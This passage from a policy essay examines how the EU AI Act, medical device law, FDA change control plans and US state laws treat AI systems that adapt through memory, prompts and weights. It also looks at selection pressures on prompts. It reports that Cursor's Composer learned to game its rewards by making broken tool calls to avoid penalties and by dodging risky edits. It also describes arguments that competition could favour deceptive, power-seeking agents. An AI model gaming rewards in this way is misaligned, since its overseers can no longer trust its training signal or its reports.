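Article 15(4) also requires providers of learning systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the assistant attributes a young woman's chest pain to anxiety and saves a note that this is common. When the next young woman arrives, it reads the note and recommends fewer heart tests. Fewer tests find fewer heart problems, so the note appears to be right. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and it can happen without any change to the weights. The provision fits agent memory well if regulators accept that writing notes is learning.

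Each note may be too small to count as a substantial modification, even if a thousand of them change the assistant a great deal. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found this kind of gradual effect in office agents, whose violations generally became more common as their memories grew. CERRE suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check of whether many minor updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that these checks would add to companies' compliance costs. For the hospital assistant, the checks seem worth the cost, because without them no single event would trigger a new assessment.

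Even without a new assessment, the manufacturer has to monitor the assistant in use and correct problems. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

### Device law and the new dates

The assistant must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has no exemption for learning. Hogan Lovells explains that a manufacturer must report any change that may affect a device's safety or performance to its notified body, the independent organisation that assessed the device. The notified body then decides whether to review only the change or the whole device. The regulation also requires software to be repeatable. If "repeatable" means giving the same output under the same conditions, a device that learns can't comply.

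In June 2025, two EU advisory groups jointly recommended that if a change is exempt under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, notified bodies should not treat it as a change under device law either. But the guidance isn't binding, and Hogan Lovells says notified bodies tend to be strict, partly because courts have increased their liability. So the manufacturer might plan its library updates correctly under the AI Act and still have to report them under device law.

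The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the Act's definition of substantial modification.

The amended Act has a different test for systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply. Such a system has to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the regulation's introduction, manufacturers may keep selling new units of the same type and model while the design stays the same.

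This could matter more for the hospital assistant than the definition of substantial modification. Suppose its manufacturer starts selling it in 2027. By 2032 every guideline in its library may be different, and it may have written thousands of notes, while its model and software stay the same. The regulation doesn't say whether the contents of a library or a memory are part of a system's design, and in ordinary English they are not. On that reading, freezing the weights and changing only the external state would help keep the assistant outside the high-risk requirements, though device law would still apply. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. These may include assistants made for public hospitals.

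### Locked algorithms and advance plans at the FDA

In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software that learns, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. Whether the hospital assistant is locked depends on what counts as its input. It is not locked if the input is just the patient's record, because the same record can lead to different advice after the library changes. If the input is everything the model reads, including the guidelines and notes, the model is locked as long as it always chooses its most likely output. This second reading describes the model accurately but does little to help a doctor who wants to know whether the advice will change.

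A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before making an important change to an authorised device. A predetermined change control plan lets it avoid this for changes the agency has approved in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer includes the plan in its original application. The FDA issued its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025.

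In *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the medical device company StarFish Medical lists the three parts a plan must have. The table shows what the hospital assistant's manufacturer might write in each part to cover its weekly updates.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each week we replace outdated guidelines with new ones from six named medical bodies, only for conditions the device already covers |
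| Modification protocol | Before each release we run 500 fixed test cases, and we withhold the update if accuracy falls below the authorised level or any recommended dose is dangerous |
| Impact assessment | New guidelines may contradict old ones or be harder to retrieve, and the test cases include examples of both |

If the manufacturer later wants to add guidelines on cancer, which the device did not cover before, that change is outside the plan and still needs the FDA's review.

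The FDA's guidance applies to "AI-enabled device software functions", a term broad enough to include a model together with its library. But StarFish Medical describes the plans as a way to authorise changes to algorithms, and new text in a library isn't obviously a change to an algorithm. A plan is also needed only for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, so the manufacturer would first have to decide whether an ordinary weekly update needs permission.

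The assistant's notes fit such a plan poorly. Each hospital's assistant would write different notes, and a note could affect the next patient within minutes, before anyone ran the 500 test cases. The manufacturer could hold new notes back until they passed the weekly tests, which would make the notes as easy to check as the library, but the assistant would learn more slowly.

### California and New York

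California's SB 53 applies to companies that develop frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes computing used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Adding a guideline to a library involves no training, so the hospital assistant's weekly updates don't count towards this threshold.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore count a new memory feature or system prompt as substantial, or only new weights. New York's RAISE Act likewise uses training compute to identify the models it covers, so it isn't aimed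 at a hospital that changes what a model reads.

### Limits on learning after release

The AI Act does not ban learning after release, and the FDA's plans are meant to make some of it easier. Under both, the manufacturer sets limits beforehand. CERRE's periodic check would go further by limiting how much change could accumulate between assessments.

An outright ban on learning would have to define the term, and the AI Act has wording that could be used for either a broad or a narrow definition. Recital 128's phrase about automatically adapting how functions are carried out would cover the assistant's notes. Article 3's definition of training data refers instead to "fitting its learnable parameters", which for a language model means its weights. Under a ban with that wording, the assistant could keep writing notes and acting on them indefinitely.

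## Does the precedent predict what freezing AI models would do?

Suppose a law banned companies from changing a model's weights after release but left its prompts, notes and tools alone. The history of servers suggests that companies would go on changing their products through whatever the ban left open. That argument has four premises:

1. People still want the system's behaviour to change after part of it is frozen.
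2. Replacing the frozen part is slow.
3. State outside the frozen part can change what the system does.
4. Changing that state costs less than replacing the frozen part.

| Premise | Servers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Need to change | Uber's settings changed about 150,000 times a week | Products, prices and laws change after training ends |
| 2. Slow replacement | About 16 minutes at Netflix | About five hours at the coding company Cursor, usually months for a large new model |
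| 3. Outside state works | Only in ways the code allows for | For most things that text can ask for, if the model has the ability |
| 4. Outside state is cheaper | A changed setting costs almost nothing | A note is cheap to write, but the model has to read it each time |

The first premise is as sound for models as for servers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes four ways a model's work can change after release, and the online shop's customer-service agent could meet all of them. It may have to start serving business customers as well as households, the returns policy may change, and customers' habits may shift slowly over the years. The agent's own actions can also change what it has to deal with next, as when creating a return label closed an order.

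The second premise is stronger for models than for servers. Tablan and colleagues write that each update to the weights requires training equipment, precautions against catastrophic forgetting (losing old abilities while learning new ones), and another round of evaluation and safety tests. A server image needs tests too, but a security patch rarely harms unrelated functions, such as how a checkout program calculates discounts.

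Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how often the model reads the notes. Suppose the shop could spend $10,000 training its agent to know the returns policy, or give it 20,000 tokens of notes that cost nothing to write. If reading a million tokens costs $1 and the agent reads the notes once per conversation, they add 2 cents to each conversation and are cheaper than training for the first 500,000 conversations. At 1,000 conversations a day, the shop would take 500 days to reach that number, and its policy would probably have changed by then. A company with a million conversations a day would reach it in 12 hours. Most organisations therefore have good reason to use text, though a few very large ones may do better by retraining.

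### Where models differ from servers

Netflix kept its changeable properties even though it could replace an image in minutes. A company that has to wait weeks for a retrained model has more reason to keep state outside the model.

Text also allows a wider range of changes than settings do, so a frozen model is easier to get round than a frozen image.

People wrote most server settings, either directly or through tools they had set up. But an agent that writes one lesson after every conversation could give the shop 1,000 new lessons a day without anyone deciding to change anything. The agent's external state would grow even if nobody was trying to get around a freeze.

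The comparison with immutable infrastructure is weakest when a model's weights lack an ability it needs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight ways of updating the small model Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, only rewrite the model's instructions, while four train all its weights. The researchers concluded that rewriting instructions was not enough in most of their settings.

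GEPA repeatedly revises a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. In one test, it revised the model's prompt for tool use, then for financial questions, then for biology questions. Accuracy on the financial questions rose by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared when the prompt was revised for biology. A company could avoid much of that loss by saving the financial prompt and loading it for financial questions. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a rule for repairing one type of programming fault enters the prompts for other types because all the types share one memory.

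Separate prompts would not help with another of the tests. The model studied companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. Each report contains very little information about this, so the model had to learn faint patterns from many reports. Before training, it was right about half the time. SDFT, a method that trains the model while keeping it close to its previous version, raised accuracy on later years to about 62 per cent, while GEPA and ACE lowered it. GEPA had mostly added general advice about financial analysis to the prompt. The 62 per cent figure is uncertain because few later years were left to test on by the end. GRPO, another training method, also did badly.

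Training a model could damage its existing knowledge more than changing its prompt did. In a test on facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, learned the most new facts. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, while the score for SDFT, which trains the model, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

These three tests used a single model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and Mirtaheri and colleagues, using a model of similar size, got better results from context than from training. If models were frozen, facts and procedures would probably move into text fairly easily, but skills that a model builds up from many faint examples probably would not.

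Engineers also adopted immutable servers voluntarily and could make exceptions. Chad Fowler planned to allow emergency repairs, and Slack still changes certificates on running machines. Teams that found it hard to move their state, such as those running large databases, could leave their servers as they were. The server history therefore mostly covers teams for whom moving state worked. A legal freeze would also apply to companies for which moving state works badly, and some of them might stop adapting their products. Others would look harder for a way round the rule than engineers who had adopted it willingly. Nobody tried to stop Netflix from changing its properties, but lawmakers could respond by restricting the notes as well.

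### Would the freeze be the cause?

Developers gave chatbots memories and let coding agents read instruction files when no law required frozen weights, so these features don't show that a freeze would push adaptation into state outside the model. Similarly, immutable servers can't explain the feature flags Flickr was already using. Developers may have wanted memory anyway. Even if the weights can change, a customer's preferences belong in a file about that customer, because training a separate model for every customer would be impractical.

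The best reply is that the weights were already frozen because of cost. *Memento-Skills* (2026) reports that most agents run on frozen models because continual updates are too expensive and complicated, and gives this as the reason for storing skills outside the model. According to *Position* (2026), most work on adapting agents has gone into longer contexts and memory systems, and typically assumes a frozen model. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of agents, reasons that if the weights can't change, lasting change has to come from the shared environment. Letta, which has a commercial interest because it sells memory software, makes the same case and expects memories to become more valuable than weights.

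The people who built the outside state gave the freeze as their reason, which is better evidence of a cause than frozen weights and memory systems appearing together. But a legal freeze would change little for companies that already never retrain, such as the online shop, which can't change the weights of the model it rents. A freeze would matter most to developers who now fix problems by training a new version, and we can't tell from today's memory products whether those fixes would move into text.

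Cursor is the closest example we have to a test. It retrained its model every few hours and still let users write standing rules for its agent. So products can keep state outside a model even when the model isn't frozen, and a freeze would probably add less of this state than the number of existing memory products might suggest.

### Other ways to keep adapting

A ban on altering a released model would not necessarily stop a developer from replacing it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor replaced its coding model, Composer, with updated versions. The company collected billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converted users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusted all the weights, tested the result for serious regressions and released it, in a cycle that took about five hours. In a live comparison,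 users kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned two bad habits. Cursor at first discarded sessions with broken tool calls, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. It also began asking the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues corrected the rewards in both cases.

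Each version of Composer stayed frozen while it was in use, like an immutable server. If a law allowed developers to replace frozen models, a developer could comply and still release new weights four times a day. But few companies have enough users to supply billions of tokens per cycle, and some replacements take longer. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open model as its predecessor, but was also training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the computing power.

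A developer can also leave the weights alone and train a small add-on. A common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so that a layer multiplies its input by *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier system, Text-to-LoRA, that generates an add-on directly from a written description of a task. With such a system, operators could change add-ons almost as easily as prompts. The file of released weights would stay the same, but the model would calculate with different numbers, so a law would have to specify whether it froze the file or the numbers the model calculates with.

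In test-time training, some of the numbers change while the model reads. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) separates the ordinary weights θ, which stay fixed during use, from a memory *S* that the model updates as each token *x* arrives:

*S*ₜ = *U*_θ(*S*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The model learns *U*_θ, the rule for updating its memory *S*, during training. The memory consists of "fast weights", which work like weights but are specific to the text the model is currently reading. Whether such a model is frozen depends on whether *S* counts as part of its weights.

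This is still mainly a research method. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests updates of this kind on open models with 1.7 to 27 billion weights. It notes that, for some designs, researchers reported gains only after tens of billions of tokens of special training. In its comparison of eight methods, In-place TTT barely changed the model's accuracy on later tasks because it reset the weights after every input. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a method intended to make a more lasting change, in which the model rewrites a passage, for example as a list of implications or a set of questions and answers, and then trains on what it has written.

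Forecasters disagree about how soon such methods will matter. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than people assume, which would undermine safety research that assumes frozen weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects better notes and longer contexts to become quite useful for continual learning during 2026 and 2027. For most companies the second forecast looks more accurate so far, though Cursor has shown that frequent retraining can work in a commercial product.

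Some companies would adapt less. The manufacturer of the hospital assistant might let its advice go slightly out of date because justifying each change to a regulator is too much work. Leaving the instructions alone would be sensible for tasks like predicting share prices, where rewriting them made the model worse.

### Could selection still act on frozen models?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour AI agents with traits that nobody wanted, such as deceiving people and seeking power. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it.

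Natural selection requires that variants differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. None of these conditions requires the weights to change. Hendrycks also points out that later versions need only be similar to earlier ones, as ideas are when one person learns them from another.

The Price equation, on which Hendrycks relies, describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

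Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, such as a prompt's accuracy, *w* is the number of copies a variant leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes made during copying. Suppose a careful prompt with 90 per cent accuracy leaves one copy, and a terse prompt with 10 per cent accuracy leaves three because it is cheaper to run. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero, but average accuracy still falls from 50 to 30 per cent, even though neither prompt has got worse.

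Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, observed this kind of decline in an experiment with groups of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid one unit per token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. In another, they paid 500 for a wrong answer and nothing for tokens.

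When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording the prompt of an agent chosen at random from the five most profitable. Nobody told the agents or Claude how the market worked.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
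| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

When tokens cost money, the surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from one original prompt. In the random condition, where prompts were reworded without selection, accuracy rose, though with only ten runs this could be chance. So rewording doesn't explain the fall in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens.

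The frozen weights helped determine the result. In all three conditions, agents that wrote more tended to be more accurate, so selecting for short answers also selected for bad arithmetic. A different model might link different traits. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which cooperation increased over generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those on GPT-4o.

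The experiment was set up to meet all three conditions for selection, and wrong answers earned money in the market that charged for tokens. A real customer would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The same process would be harder to notice in work that customers can't easily check, such as legal research.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people decide which AI systems survive, and mostly choose helpful and obedient ones. He compares this to domestication and thinks AI systems would develop a desire for dominance only if someone programmed it or if they went through thousands of generations of blind selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which limits how well they can detect rare catastrophic failures.

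Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment gives some support to both sides. People set the price of tokens, so the process was closer to breeding than to blind evolution, and no agent tried to gain power. Yet it produced a serious defect that nobody had chosen, much as breeding dogs for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing.

### A verdict for each kind of state

Prompts meet all three conditions, since anyone can copy a prompt exactly, reword it or abandon it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who copy the assistants and prompts of more successful users. Pilgrim and colleagues showed that selection among prompts can produce an unwanted trait. Neither study measures how often real companies copy each other's prompts, so it is unknown how strong selection is outside the laboratory.

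Skills are files, so they are as easy to copy as prompts. *EvoSkill-S1* (2026) deliberately evolves them. One model generates new skills from existing ones, an evaluator guides which of them enter the collection, and the model that uses the skills stays fixed. Selection could plausibly favor unwanted traits in skills too. Mao and colleagues found that learned skills often made agents both more useful and more harmful, so a company that copied the most useful skills might also make its agents more harmful. But their experiment did not track how skills spread between agents.

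An agent's tools and the rest of its program also vary and pass from one version to the next, as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. As Boudry notes, the system's designers chose the tests that determined which agents did well, so the system is clear evidence of inheritance and selection, but only under human control.

Memories can pass on whatever an agent has picked up in use. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this Lamarckian, after the theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, and warns that private information and planted falsehoods can be inherited in the same way. Selection among whole memory stores is probably weak, because companies have little reason to share stores containing customers' details with rivals.

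Selection among the notes within one memory may be stronger. In Spark, agents rate the notes they retrieve, and these ratings affect how high each note ranks in later searches. A note that only seems useful could therefore reach many agents.

A retrieval index of documents written by people passes on its contents accurately but creates few new variants. That changes if agents add their own writing, because the index then works like a memory. Credentials and product switches can vary between systems, but they carry too little information for much to evolve.

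These differences matter for regulation. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, including prompts and skills as well as weights. Müller and his co-authors want people to have absolute, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. A government might be able to control weights that a few companies keep on their own computers, but it would be much harder to control a prompt that anyone can copy.
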